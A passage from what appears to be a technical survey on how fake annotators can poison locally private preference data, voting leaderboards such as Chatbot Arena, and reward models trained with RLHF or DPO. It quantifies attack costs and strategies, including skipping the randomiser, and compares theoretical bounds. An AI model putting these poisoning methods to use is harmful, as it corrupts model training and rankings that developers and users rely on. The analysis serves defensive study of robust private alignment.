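or about 1,000 for each of these two items. The difference between the counts then has a standard deviation of about 45. Seventeen fake users therefore give the rival only an even chance of finishing ahead. For a 95% chance, the attacker has to add another 1.645 standard deviations, or 74 reports, which brings the total to about 90. At the prices Cao and colleagues cite for phone-verified Google accounts, 90 of them would cost between $2.70 and $45.

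The ranking was unreliable even without an attack. The average lead is 17 reports with a standard deviation of 45, so noise alone puts the rival ahead about 35% of the time. The 17 fake users raise that modestly, to 50%. Two items would have to differ by about 4,400 people for the collector to order them correctly 95% of the time, and the average item has only 1,000 holders.

The table repeats the calculation for other privacy budgets, with the same two items.

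| Privacy budget | Chance that noise alone reverses the order | Fake reports for an even chance | Fake reports for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 44% | 7 | 80 |
| ε = 1 | 35% | 17 | 90 |
| ε = 2 | 9% | 60 | 135 |
| ε = 4 | almost none | 350 | 420 |

The standard deviation stays close to 45 throughout, so the attacker always needs about 75 extra reports to be certain of the result. The share of the honest gap that remains after noise is added changes with ε. At ε = 0.5, the collector has almost no information about which item is ahead, and an attacker who wants a particular answer needs the fake reports mostly to overcome chance.

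A collector could rank one item above another only when the lead is larger than noise would explain, and report a tie otherwise. In this example, the two items would usually tie at ε = 1. An attacker would then need about 90 fake reports for an even chance of putting the rival clearly ahead, five times as many as without the rule. The rule is worth using because it removes rankings that may only reflect noise, but 90 accounts are still less than 0.1% of the users.

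### Tests on three datasets

Zhan and colleagues tested the attack on a synthetic dataset of 100,000 users and 100 items, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. They also used census data on the ages of 45,222 people, with 74 distinct ages, and 740,728 San Francisco Fire Department alarm records, in which the items are 311 unit IDs. By default, 5% of users were fake, ε was 1 and there were ten targets.

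They compared the greedy attack with simpler forms of input and output poisoning, in which each fake user picks non-target items at random.

The greedy attack was the most effective at lowering the targets on all three datasets. Random output poisoning also worked well against kRR and OUE. Against OLH, only the greedy attack had much effect, because a bucket that contains a random non-target item often contains some targets too. Lying generally had little effect under any protocol.

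All the attacks gained more as the share of fake users rose from 0.1% to 10%. The greedy attack gained less as ε rose from 0.5 to 6, because weaker noise leaves wider gaps to close. It gained more as Zhan and colleagues raised the number of targets from 1 to 20. With a single target, the attacker has to bring up rivals from further and further behind, so each overtaking takes more fake users than the one before. Adding targets helps because more rivals then sit just below one of them.

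Raising targets was easier than lowering them. Against kRR, when ε was 3 or less, spreading the fake reports evenly over the targets worked about as well as the greedy rule. On the synthetic data at ε = 1, the gap to close was about 109 reports, and 5,000 fake users divided evenly among ten targets supply 500 each. Simple attacks also worked for lowering targets under OUE at small ε, where even random reports came close to the maximum. Careful planning matters most to an attacker with few accounts. A collector who expects a 5% fake share at a strict privacy budget should assume that a clumsy attacker will also succeed.

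Zhan and colleagues also let the attacker use more fake accounts on each overtaking to raise its chance of success from 50% to as much as 99%. The total gain changed little because this left fewer accounts for other overtakings, and the researchers advise against going above 90%. That advice suits an attacker who wants as many overtakings as possible, but one who wants a particular product to beat another would still use the extra accounts.

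The attack also works on lists of the k most popular items. About 1% fake users on the synthetic data, and 5% on the other two datasets, were enough to move every target into or out of the top 20.

So far the attacker has known how many honest users hold each item. Zhan and colleagues also tested two attackers who knew less. One had only noisy frequencies, of the kind a collector might have published earlier, and still achieved at least 90% of the full gain. The other knew only the order of the items and rough values for the highest and lowest frequencies. It assumed the rest were evenly spaced and achieved at least 80%. Noise brings the counts closer together, so nearly any item ranked just below a target can overtake it with few fake users, and an attacker can find those items in a published ranking. Publishing only the order would therefore protect a collector very little.

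### Rankings built from pairwise votes

Rankings of language models, or of several responses to the same prompt, usually come from pairwise votes. As in a ranking of listed items, the gaps between neighbours determine how reliable the order is. In *Rate-Optimal Rank Aggregation with Private Pairwise Rankings*, Xu, Sun and Cheng (2024) studied votes that honest people pass through randomised response. They proved that the expected share of wrongly ordered pairs falls exponentially with the number of votes, at a rate that depends on the square of the gap between neighbouring items. With a fixed number of votes, the smallest gap the collector can resolve grows in proportion to c(ε).

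Output poisoning reduces the number of fake users an attacker needs by much less for pairwise votes than for the list. A vote has two possible values, so its report weight at ε = 1 is 2.2, compared with 59 for kRR on 100 items. Suppose 100,000 people compare the same two responses and one leads by 1,000 votes. Noise alone would reverse this lead only about 5% of the time. An attacker needs 462 fake votes for an even chance of reversing it and about 920 for a 95% chance, compared with 17 and 90 for the list.

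A pairwise vote also counts against the losing response, so an attacker can lower a response directly by voting against it in any pairing, without having to raise its rivals one at a time. The Bradley–Terry model gives the attacker another route because it fits all the scores together. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that a vote between two models can change the rank of a third. When users report items from a list, by contrast, each report adds only to the counts of the items it supports.

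Pairwise rankings can be fragile even without privacy noise or fake users. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader of a ranking. On data from Chatbot Arena, the public voting site now called Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models. In both votes, one of the leading models had lost to a model ranked below 40th, and such upsets count heavily in the Bradley–Terry loss.

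The MT-bench ranking, based on 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, was much more robust. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%, to change the leader. They suggest that the experts and the questions explain the difference. MT-bench also compares only six models, so it may have fewer close contests than a ranking of 64.

A fake annotator adds votes, and changing a ranking this way usually takes more votes than removing well-chosen ones. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed the leader on the same Chatbot Arena data by adding 9 votes or by removing 5. Their search missed the two-vote removal that Huang and colleagues found, so the minimum number of added votes may also be lower than they reported. On MT-bench, adding votes equal to 5% of the dataset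 did not change the leader.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tested a stricter condition, in which one model overtakes another only if their confidence intervals no longer overlap. This took 13 times as many changes on average. For one pair of neighbours in the middle of the Chatbot Arena ranking, the number of added votes rose from 2 to 26. As in the kRR example, requiring a clear lead means the attack must be several times larger, but it is still small. However, their attacker chooses which models to compare as well as who wins. If a project assigns comparisons to its annotators, an attacker can't choose the models and would need more votes.

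None of these pairwise studies combines private votes with fake voters. *Private Rank Aggregation under Local Differential Privacy* (2019) built rankings from noisy preferences and left strategic voting to future work. In *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (2022), Datar and Rajkumar studied malicious voters, but without privacy noise. They showed that Rank Centrality, a popular way to turn pairwise votes into a ranking, performs badly even when a small fixed share of voters is malicious. They also designed an alternative that works as long as most voters are honest.

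Training data for a reward model has fewer labels per item than any of these rankings. A leaderboard collects hundreds or thousands of votes on each model, but a pair of responses may have only one label, and if that label is fake, it can reverse the pair's recorded order.

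## Where the privacy noise enters a preference pipeline

How much a fake label counts depends on what the privacy guarantee covers, who adds the noise, and what form the answers take, all of which the collector decides before anyone answers. A fake label can count nearly a hundred times as much in one project as in another with the same ε and the same number of annotators.

### What the guarantee covers

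The narrowest guarantee protects only the label, which is the annotator's choice. Chowdhury and colleagues use this guarantee and treat the prompts as public, because developers typically draw them from an existing dataset. It suits a project that hires people to compare responses to prompts it supplies.

Protecting only the label doesn't suit a chatbot whose users write the prompts themselves. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks about changing the medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease. The message contains no name, but its details together could identify the writer, and the model's replies repeat some of them. Cho and Sun therefore protect the whole record: the prompt, both responses and the label.

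A device can easily randomise a binary label, but adding enough noise to a paragraph of text to satisfy LDP would remove almost all of what the person wrote. Methods that protect whole records typically rely on a trusted trainer to add the noise while fitting the model.

The broadest guarantee covers everything a person submits. If someone answers ten comparisons and each label has its own privacy budget of 1, the budgets add up to 10 in the worst case, and the ratio in the definition of LDP can reach about 22,000, compared with 2.7 for a single label. Ten comparisons of political answers may all indicate support for the same party. A per-person guarantee limits the combined privacy loss by fixing the total budget, which the collector must then divide among the labels.

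### Who runs the randomiser

In the local model, the annotator's own device adds the noise. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) note in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* that some labellers may be unwilling, or legally unable, to share their raw feedback. Adding noise on the device means they never have to share it, but a fake annotator can skip the noise step.

An annotation platform could add the noise instead. It would collect the true labels, randomise them, and forward only the noisy ones to the developer. A fake annotator could still lie, but the platform would flip her label as often as anyone else's, so her lie would have no more influence than an honest answer, as with the shuffler described earlier. But annotators would have to trust the platform, and an attacker who broke into it could send any labels under every annotator's name.

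Whether an annotator can bypass the randomisation depends on whose machine runs the code. If the platform's web page randomises the label in the annotator's browser, the annotator can bypass it, however the platform's documentation describes the arrangement.

The trainer can also collect the true labels and add noise during training, which is called central privacy. This protects annotators from people who study the finished model, but not from the trainer.

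| Who adds the noise | Who else sees the true label | Can a fake annotator skip the noise? | Weight of a fake label at ε = 1, relative to an honest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's device | Nobody | Yes, unless the device has to prove that it ran the randomiser | 2.16 |
| Annotation platform | The platform | No | 1 |
| Trainer | The trainer | No | 1 |

The last column covers a single pair of responses. It compares the average effects of two labels on a count where a vote for one response cancels a vote for the other.

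### One pair or a whole ranking

For a single pair, the report weight at ε = 1 is c(1) = 2.16, so one fake report has about the same effect as two liars. In the census experiment, the equivalent was 55 liars under kRR and 32 under OUE. Those attacks were stronger because they exploited a long list of possible values and multiple targets, which a two-way label lacks.

Longer answers bring it back. Suppose a project asks each annotator to put four responses in order. There are 24 possible orders, and kRR can treat them as a list of 24 items. The report weight is then

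(e^ε + d − 1)/(e^ε − 1) = (2.718 + 23)/1.718 ≈ 15.

With five responses there are 120 orders, and the weight is 71.

| Answer, at ε = 1 | Report weight |
|---|---|
| Better of two responses | 2.16 |
| Best of four responses, kRR | 3.3 |
| One item from a list of any length, OUE | 4.3 |
| Full order of four responses, kRR | 15 |
| One item from a list of 102, kRR | 60 |
| Full order of five responses, kRR | 71 |
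| Ten pairs from one person, a tenth of the budget each | 20 |
| A hundred pairs from one person, a hundredth each | 200 |

The weight for a full order applies to every pair within it. Under kRR with 24 orders, a device in effect sends the true order about 7% of the time and an order drawn at random from all 24 the other 93%. A random order puts response A above B half the time, so the share of reports with A above B stays close to 50% whatever people prefer. To recover the true share, the collector has to multiply the distance from 50% by 15. The same correction applies to the other five pairs, so one fake order shifts six comparisons at once, each with a weight of 15.

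Asking each person for a full order also gives the collector less information about each pair than asking for a single comparison. Wu and colleagues show that randomised response shrinks the effective sample size from n to n/c(ε)², so at ε = 1 a noisy label carries about a fifth as much information as a clean one. The same reasoning gives n/15² for full orders of four responses, so 10,000 noisy orders would provide about as much information about any one pair as 45 clean answers. If the collector instead asked each person about one of the six pairs at random, about 1,667 people would label each pair, and their answers would be as informative as about 356 clean ones.

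The collector has to draw the pair. If the device draws it, fake annotators can all claim to have drawn the attacker's target pair. Their share of the labels on that pair could then be up to six times their share of the accounts, which brings the effective weight back to about 13 when there are few fake annotators. Cheu and colleagues found the same weakness when users drew their own splits of a long list.

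### One budget for many labels

Annotators rarely give just one label. If the collector splits a person's total budget of 1 equally among ten labels, each label gets ε = 0.1 and a report weight of 20. With a hundred labels, each gets ε = 0.01 and a weight of 200. The weight grows in proportion to the number of labels because c(ε) is close to 2/ε for small ε.

A fake account also supplies as many labels as an honest one. In the ten-label design, each of its labels counts as much as 20 honest labels, so the account offsets 20 honest people. In the hundred-label design it offsets 200, so an evenly split population would look unanimous if half a percent of the accounts were fake.

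The collector also gains nothing by splitting each person's privacy budget across more labels. If a thousand people each give one label at ε = 1, their labels are equivalent to about 214 clean ones. If they each give ten labels at ε = 0.1, the 10,000 labels are equivalent to about 25 clean ones. At a hundred labels each, the 100,000 labels are equivalent to between two and three. Under a strict per-person budget, then, taking one label from each person is both more accurate and less exposed to poisoning. But a project that needs 100,000 labels would have to find 100,000 people, and an open sign-up large enough to attract them is also easy for an attacker to join.

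The alternative is to give each label its own budget of 1 and let the total grow. Fake labels then keep a weight of 2.16, but someone who answers a hundred questions has a total budget of 100, which provides practically no protection for views that affect all their answers. A collector who advertises "ε = 1" should say whether that is per label or per person, because the two designs differ enormously in privacy and in exposure to fake labels.

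### Reporting only the better half of a ranking

*Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a randomiser for people who rank several responses to a prompt. It uses the full ranking but sends only a noisy version of the top half. The trainer then treats the responses in that half as desirable and the rest as undesirable. These labels are enough for KTO, a training method that learns from responses individually marked good or bad.

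In their experiments there are eight responses and the device reports four. Each response earns points according to its rank: 3.5 for the best, 2.5 for the next, and so on down to −3.5 for the worst. A set of four scores the sum of its members' points, and the device picks a set z at random with probability proportional to

exp(η · score(z)), where η = ε/4.

Moving one response to a different place in the ranking changes the score of any set by at most 4, so it changes the probability of any report by a factor of at most e^ε. In general, when the device reports B of m responses, η is ε divided by the larger of B and m−B.

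This adds the most noise where the annotator's opinion is weakest. At ε = 1, the reported half includes the best response 73% of the time and the worst 27%, exactly as if they had been a single pair under ordinary randomised response. It includes the fourth- and fifth-ranked responses, on either side of the dividing line, 54% and 46% of the time. Chen and colleagues compare this with randomising each of the eight good-or-bad marks separately at ε/2, which keeps each mark 62% of the time regardless of rank.

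The formula also gives the report weight. Suppose fake annotators try to make response X beat Y by skipping the randomiser and always sending a set that includes X but not Y. One such report offsets 2.16 honest annotators who rank Y first and X last, but about 14 who rank Y fourth and X fifth, because their reports barely distinguish the two. Under the simpler method, it offsets 4.1 in both cases. The rank-aware randomiser is therefore less exposed than the simpler method when annotators rank the two responses far apart, and more exposed when they rank them close together. These ratios hold even though the trainer here never rescales the labels, because the noise weakens the honest signal but not the fake one.

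The figure of 2.16 is as good as for a single pair, but it comes with a weaker privacy guarantee. Chen and colleagues limit the ratio only for rankings that differ by moving one response. Between two opposite rankings, the score of a set can change by 16, and the ratio can reach e⁴, or about 55. The usual definition of LDP at ε = 1 limits the ratio to e for any two rankings, which would require cutting η to 1/16. The weight of a fake report on the best and worst responses would then rise to 8, or 16 with the simpler method. Both are still far below the weight of about 23,500 for kRR on all 40,320 orders of eight responses.

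In tests with about 60,000 ranked lists, the rank-aware method did somewhat better than the simpler one at the same ε. A small model trained with the rank-aware method at ε = 1 won 52.9% of comparisons against its starting point, averaged over four measures. The simpler method reached 51.1%, and KTO without privacy reached 60.8%. A scoring model, not people, produced the rankings, and Chen and colleagues did not test fake annotators.

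### When a trusted trainer adds the noise

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, protect labels with a method called PrivDPO, in which the trainer knows the true labels and randomises their effect on the model. As in reward-model training, the strength of a DPO label's push, ψ, is the probability the model currently gives to the opposite choice. Reversing the label changes the push from ψ to ψ − 1, along the same line. PrivDPO replaces ψ with

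- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), or
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), otherwise.

At ε = 1, the trainer's push is ψ + 0.58 about 73% of the time and ψ − 1.58 the rest of the time. The average is exactly ψ, so each label, including a fake one, counts once on average.

Honest annotators' labels would train the model in the same way if the noise were added on the device. Each annotator's device would flip the label 27% of the time, and the trainer would use ψ + 0.58 or ψ − 1.58 depending on the label it received. But a fake annotator could skip the flip and choose between the two pushes, which differ by 2.16. Under PrivDPO the trainer does the flipping, so her choice of label moves the average push by only 1, less than half as much.

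PrivDPO also performs well when everyone is honest. On Anthropic's public dataset of 161,000 dialogue comparisons, a three-billion-parameter model trained at ε = 1 matched 63.6% of the held-out human choices, compared with 64.8% without privacy. Training on randomly flipped labels without correcting for the flips gave 60.3%. Jiang and colleagues also tried the standard way of protecting whole records, which adds noise to every parameter's update, but it reached only 55% even at ε = 16.

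The guarantee at a given ε holds only for a single pass through the data, and a second pass would double the privacy budget. It also requires changing the preliminary training that usually comes before DPO, because that training normally imitates the preferred responses and would reveal which ones they were. Jiang and colleagues train on both responses equally at that stage.

Cho and Sun, who protect the whole record, add noise only while training the reward model. They keep a language model's features fixed and train one linear layer on top with standard DP-SGD, which caps the length of each record's gradient and adds noise to the total. If the features of any response have length at most L, no record's gradient can be longer than 2L. They then use the finished reward model to pick the best of several responses from an unchanged language model. This step uses no further privacy budget because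 it doesn't access the comparisons again. Earlier designs that add noise to both stages have to divide the data or the budget between them.

The cap also applies to fake records, but they can still count for more than honest ones. Where users write the prompts, an attacker can choose the text as well as the label. A record comes close to the limit of 2L when its two responses have very different features and the model assigns its label a low probability, while an ordinary honest record may fall well short.

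A trusted trainer can also use the private records to produce artificial ones. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) turn each record into the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses, sort these differences into five clusters, and train a small reward model on each cluster, adding noise at every step. They then use a language model to generate five responses to each public prompt, pick a cluster at random with probability proportional to its size, and use that cluster's reward model to select the best and worst responses. The resulting pairs can be used to train any number of models with no further loss of privacy.

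Again, nobody who submits a record can skip the noise. The clusters are meant to preserve different tastes, and Gao and Yang expect people with similar preferences to produce differences that point the same way. They did not test this, but fake annotators who all push in one direction would also produce such differences, and might dominate a cluster of their own. That cluster's reward model would then label a share of the artificial pairs roughly equal to the fake share, without honest records in the cluster to counteract it.

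### How many fake records group privacy covers

Differential privacy limits what any one record can do to the outcome, which looks like protection against fake records too. In the central setting, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any outcome E,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

The small number δ allows for rare failures of the ε limit. Let E be something the collector wants to avoid, such as a reward model that prefers the attacker's product in a set of test prompts, and let P₀ be its probability when all the records are honest. Replacing one honest record with a fake one raises the probability to at most e^ε · P₀ + δ. Replacing a second applies the same inequality again and gives at most e^2ε · P₀ + e^ε · δ + δ. After k replacements,

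P_k ≤ e^kε · P₀ + δ · (e^kε − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This is the group-privacy bound. It holds however cleverly the attacker writes the k records, and it makes no assumption about the model.

The bound grows exponentially with the number of fake records, k. With δ = 0 and P₀ = 1%, the bound at ε = 1 is 2.7% for one fake record, 7% for two, 20% for three and 55% for four. For five it exceeds 100% and is no longer informative. At ε = 0.1 it first exceeds 100% with 47 fake records, and at ε = 8 with just one. In general, the bound is informative only while k is below ln(1/P₀)/ε. That limit doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more honest records doesn't raise it.

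The δ term can make the bound uninformative on its own. Gao and Yang set δ to one divided by the number of records, and their smallest dataset has 14,167. At ε = 1, the δ term then exceeds 100% with 11 fake records (0.08% of the dataset), so the bound doesn't limit even the probability of outcomes that honest data would never produce. With 100,000 records, a 5% fake share and a P₀ of 1%, the bound would be informative only if ε were below 0.001, while Gao and Yang tested values from 0.5 to 8.

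If the bound is above 100%, the collector can't rely on the privacy guarantee to limit the attack, but the attack may still fail. For example, five fake labels among 100,000 will hardly affect a model under PrivDPO, because each counts once on average. The guarantee is useful against an attacker with a handful of records when ε is small.

The value of k depends on the unit of protection. If the guarantee covers single records and each account may submit a hundred, one fake account can give k = 100. If it covers everything a person submits, k is the number of fake accounts. The bound also applies to noise added on the device, but only for fake annotators who lie and then run the randomiser. The guarantee does not cover one who skips the randomiser, because her report lacks the randomness that the inequality relies on.

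### What organisations do in practice

The closest deployed system comes from Apple, which polls the devices of users who have agreed to share analytics. For Genmoji, a feature that draws custom emoji from a written description, Apple sends a device a fragment of a prompt, and the device reports whether it has seen that fragment. The answer is sometimes true and sometimes random, and Apple sets the noise so that it can detect a term only after hundreds of people have used it.

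For longer texts, Apple has a language model write many made-up emails and sends numerical summaries of them to a small number of devices. Each device compares these summaries with a few of its user's recent emails and reports, with noise, which made-up email is closest. Apple then uses the made-up emails chosen most often to produce training or test data. It can also write variations on them, such as by replacing tennis with soccer, and poll devices again.

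As in frequency estimation, an attacker's fake devices could skip the noise and push a chosen email up the list. The attacker could choose only among texts that Apple had written, and only if Apple happened to poll the fake devices. Apple receives the answers without an IP address or any identifier that could link them to an account, which protects users but leaves Apple less information for spotting a group of fake devices.

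The devices report only which topics and phrases are common, not which responses users prefer. Apple states as a principle that it doesn't train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions.

Federated schemes come closer to collecting preferences, but they protect them differently. In *FedRLHF*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025) keep each person's feedback on their own device, where it adjusts a local copy of the model. The device sends only the change in the model's parameters, and a server averages the changes from all devices. Fan and colleagues mention differential privacy as an optional extra for applications that need a formal guarantee. Without it, a fake device has no randomiser to skip, but plain averaging sets no limit on the size of a change. A fake device among a thousand could multiply its change by a thousand and move the shared model as far as if every device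 had sent the original change. That is worse than any report weight in the table above, so an operator would need to cap the changes or use a median, which Fan and colleagues list as a possible replacement for the average. They tested the scheme on film ratings and film reviews.

It is unclear whether any laboratory trains a reward model on preference labels that annotators' devices have randomised. The work on private preference learning described here consists of proofs and experiments on public or simulated data. None of it reports a deployment, though a company could have deployed such a system without disclosing it. For now, a collector has to estimate such a system's exposure to attack from its design, without a record of attacks on a real one.

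## How far fake labels move a privately trained reward model

Vulnerability to fake labels is easiest to calculate when everyone labels the same pair of responses. Suppose 10,000 honest people compare responses A and B, 60% prefer B, and an attacker wants A to rank higher.

### One choice, labelled many times

Score a preference for A as +1 and a preference for B as −1. The collector's correction multiplies each noisy vote by c(ε), so an honest vote counts on average as the person's true preference, and the average over all honest people is −0.2. A fake user who lies and then runs the randomiser adds +1 on average. One who skips the randomiser adds c(ε) every time. If each fake vote adds w, A draws level when the fake share β satisfies

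β · w = (1 − β) · 0.2, which gives β = 0.2/(w + 0.2).

For liars, w is 1, so the attacker needs 2,000 of them. For fake users who skip the randomiser at ε = 1 per label, w is 2.16, so 924 are enough. If each person's budget of 1 must cover ten labels, w rises to 20 and 100 fake users are enough. Those 100 accounts also vote on the other nine comparisons, so they can tie ten such contests at once.

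| How the fake users vote | Fake share for a tie | Fake share for a 95% chance that A wins | Standard deviation of the honest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, ε = 1 per label | 16.7% | 19.3% | 1.1 points |
| Skip the randomiser, ε = 1 per label | 8.5% | 9.8% | 1.1 points |
| Skip the randomiser, budget of 1 over ten labels | 1.0% | 2.6% | 10 points |

The last column gives the typical error in B's estimated share when nobody cheats. At ε = 1, B's ten-point margin over an even split is nine standard deviations, so noise almost never reverses it. With ten labels per person, that margin is only one standard deviation, and noise alone puts A ahead 16% of the time.

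For yes-or-no data, Cheu and colleagues proved a lower bound on error with a noise term of order 1/(ε√n) and a term of order m/(εn) for m fake users. Both terms scale with 1/ε, so the fake-user term exceeds the noise term once m passes roughly √n, whatever the privacy budget. With 10,000 labels, that is about 100 fake users.

An attacker needs fewer fake users to tie a closer contest. At ε = 1, output poisoning ties a 51–49 contest with a fake-user share of 0.9%, while a 90–10 contest requires 27%.

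The Bradley–Terry model turns these shares into scores. A 60–40 preference for B gives a score gap of 0.41. With a 5% fake share, lying reduces the gap to 0.28 and output poisoning at ε = 1 reduces it to 0.16. In the ten-label design, the same 5% reverses the gap, making nine people in ten appear to prefer A.

### A linear reward model

Reward models learn from many different pairs at once. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, studied the simplest such model. It represents each response, together with its prompt, as a fixed list of numbers called features, such as the response's length or whether it contains a warning. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and training finds the weights, θ.

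For each comparison, let x be the first response's features minus the second's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers the first response with probability σ(θ·x), where θ·x is the difference between the two responses' scores, so fitting the reward model is ordinary logistic regression.

Let z be the noisy label, 1 if it favours the first response and 0 if it favours the second. Zhou and colleagues shift and scale it:

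ỹ = (z + p − 1) · c(ε), with p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1).

This is the correction from the tax survey, (z − q)/(p − q), written another way. At ε = 1 it turns a 1 into 1.58 and a 0 into −0.58. They then minimise the average over all comparisons of

−ln(1 − σ(θ·x)) − ỹ · θ·x.

This would be the usual log loss if ỹ were the true label. The label appears in the formula only as a multiplier, and ỹ equals the true label on average, so the corrected loss equals the usual log loss on average.

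A single ordinary label pushes the score gap less as the model's predicted probability approaches the label, with the push fading to zero. But a single corrected label at ε = 1 always pushes with a strength of at least 0.58, because its value is either 1.58 or −0.58 and predicted probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If a pair had only one label and shared no features with any other pair, its score gap would therefore grow without limit. Zhou and colleagues prevent this by bounding the length of θ.

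### Corruption before and after the noise

Their attacker can inspect the whole dataset and change at most a share α of the labels to any value. They consider two orders. In corruption-then-LDP, the attacker changes true labels, and the randomiser then adds noise to the whole set of labels. In LDP-then-corruption, the randomiser runs first and the attacker changes the noisy labels.

The first order corresponds to input poisoning and the second to output poisoning, with α as the fake share β. Under input poisoning, changing a label alters the true answer by 1, and the noise and its correction cancel out on average. Under output poisoning, changing a label moves ỹ from −0.58 to 1.58 or back, a distance of c(ε). In the proof, this difference gives output poisoning an extra factor of c(ε).

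Zhou and colleagues measure the damage by how much average reward the final language model loses compared with a better one, judged by the true reward. Without the factors that both settings share, the loss is at most of order

- √α + c(ε)√(d/n) when corruption comes first, and
- c(ε)√α + c(ε)√(d/n) when it comes second,

where d is the number of features. The term with n is sampling noise, including the privacy noise, and more honest labels reduce it. The term with α stays the same unless they also dilute the fake share.

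If attackers act at both stages, the two corruption terms add together. An annotator who misreads the instructions but still runs the randomiser counts as first-stage corruption, so the collector should count honest mistakes and skipped randomisers separately. Using the method does not require knowing α or which setting applies.

Statisticians had found the same difference in simpler problems. *On robustness and local differential privacy* (2022) found that when data are contaminated before the privacy noise is added, stronger privacy does not increase the error from contamination. *Robust Estimation of Discrete Distributions under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) examined contamination after the noise, for users who each hold a batch of observations, and found that the procedure that works well with honest users was not robust.

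Unlike the attacker in these theorems, fake annotators add their own labels instead of changing other people's, and each sees only her own tasks. Both differences help the collector, though perhaps not much. *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) compared error bounds for attackers who add reports and attackers who can replace them. The bounds differed only by a factor of √(ln n), which is about 3 for 10,000 reports. The theorems for reward models also assume that the attacker changes only labels, so they don't cover a chatbot whose fake users can write the prompts and thus choose the features too.

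### Tighter bounds, and what makes them optimal

When the fake share α is 5%, √α is 0.22, more than four times as large. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) reduced the corruption terms to α and c(ε)α by reanalysing an existing method without changing it.

That method comes from *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It adds a penalty to DPO for favouring responses that the starting model rarely gives, and replaces the log loss with the squared difference between the predicted preference and the corrected label. It works for general sets of models, not only linear ones. When a model is confidently wrong about a label, the log loss can be arbitrarily large, while the squared loss has a maximum that rises as privacy gets stronger. With labels written as +1 and −1, this maximum is 4 without privacy noise, 10 at ε = 1 and 442 at ε = 0.1.

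| Corruption term, without shared factors | Lying, then noise | Noise, then corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, linear models | √α | c(ε)√α |
| *Square χPO* | √α | √(c(ε)α) |
| Weng and colleagues | α | c(ε)α |

At ε = 1 and a 5% fake share, the bound for output poisoning on the method in *Square χPO* falls from 0.33 to 0.11. The bound for lying falls proportionally more, from 0.22 to 0.05, so the relative gap between the two bounds widens.

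Weng and colleagues call these terms optimal because matching lower bounds exist for an easier problem. If every comparison has the same single feature, the regression reduces to estimating one average, as in the 60–40 example. Zhou and Zhang, in *Locally Private and Robust Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that for ε up to 1, no combination of randomiser and analysis method can guarantee an error below order α when corruption comes before randomisation, or α/ε when it comes after. They also proved lower bounds for choosing the best of several options from recorded rewards. The same limits apply to learning from preferences, which is at least as hard because a preference reveals less than a reward.

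Zhou and Zhang attribute the gap to the effect Cheu and colleagues described, in which privatizing answers shrinks the differences between them. An attacker who controls a share α of the reports can hide a difference of about α in the reports, which corresponds to a difference of about α/ε in the true answers.

"Optimal" here describes how the damage grows with α and ε. The bounds still contain a large multiplier, which the lower bounds don't match.

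The improvement from √α to α also depends on a weaker attacker. Weng and colleagues use Huber corruption, a standard model in robust statistics, in which every label has the same chance α of coming from a bad source, so fake labels spread evenly across comparisons. With a 5% share, the expected corrected label on every comparison is off by at most about 0.05c(ε). If the attacker instead puts all the fake labels on 5% of the comparisons, the labels there can be off by c(ε) while the rest are correct. The root-mean-square error is then √0.05 · c(ε), or 0.22c(ε), which is where the √α in the earlier linear result comes from. Weng and colleagues leave open the problem of attackers who choose their targets, for general sets of models. A collector who can't control who labels what should therefore use the √α bound.

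They also proved bounds for training that generates new responses and collects new labels as it goes. The corruption terms are again α and c(ε)α, and lower bounds for a simpler sequential problem support the gap between them. Collecting labels adaptively therefore doesn't remove the extra exposure to output poisoning.

### Ordinary log loss

Chowdhury and colleagues had introduced a corrected loss because their analysis of plain maximum likelihood gave a worse error rate. Weng and colleagues showed that the analysis was at fault. Maximum likelihood achieves a near-optimal rate under privacy noise, provided that the trainer includes the known chance of a flip in the model of how labels arise. If the reward model predicts that people choose the first response with probability P, the chance that the noisy label favours it is

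P/c(ε) + 1/(e^ε + 1),

or 0.46P + 0.27 at ε = 1. The trainer applies the usual log loss to this probability, without shifting or scaling the labels.

This does not protect against fake users in the 60–40 example. The best-fitting P is the one that reproduces the observed vote share. That P equals the corrected estimate, so the same 8.5% of fake users produces a tie.

In a shared model, the two losses weight pairs differently. When a label contradicts an answer the model is 95% sure of, the flip-aware loss at ε = 1 treats the disagreement as mostly due to the randomiser, so the label pushes on the gap only a third as hard as it would if the model were undecided. Under the corrected loss, it pushes about 40% harder than in the undecided case. The flip-aware loss could therefore weaken fake labels on pairs the model is already sure of, but it would also slow correction by honest labels when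 the model has already been trained on fake ones. Weng and colleagues leave open whether any guarantee holds for log loss with fake labels.

### Leaving out the correction

A trainer can't avoid the extra exposure by treating the noisy labels as if they were true. No label would have a weight above 1, but at ε = 1 the honest preference would also stay at its noisy strength, 54.6 to 45.4 instead of 60 to 40. Fake labels would still produce a tie if they made up 8.5% of the total, because the correction, as with rankings, doesn't change which response is ahead.

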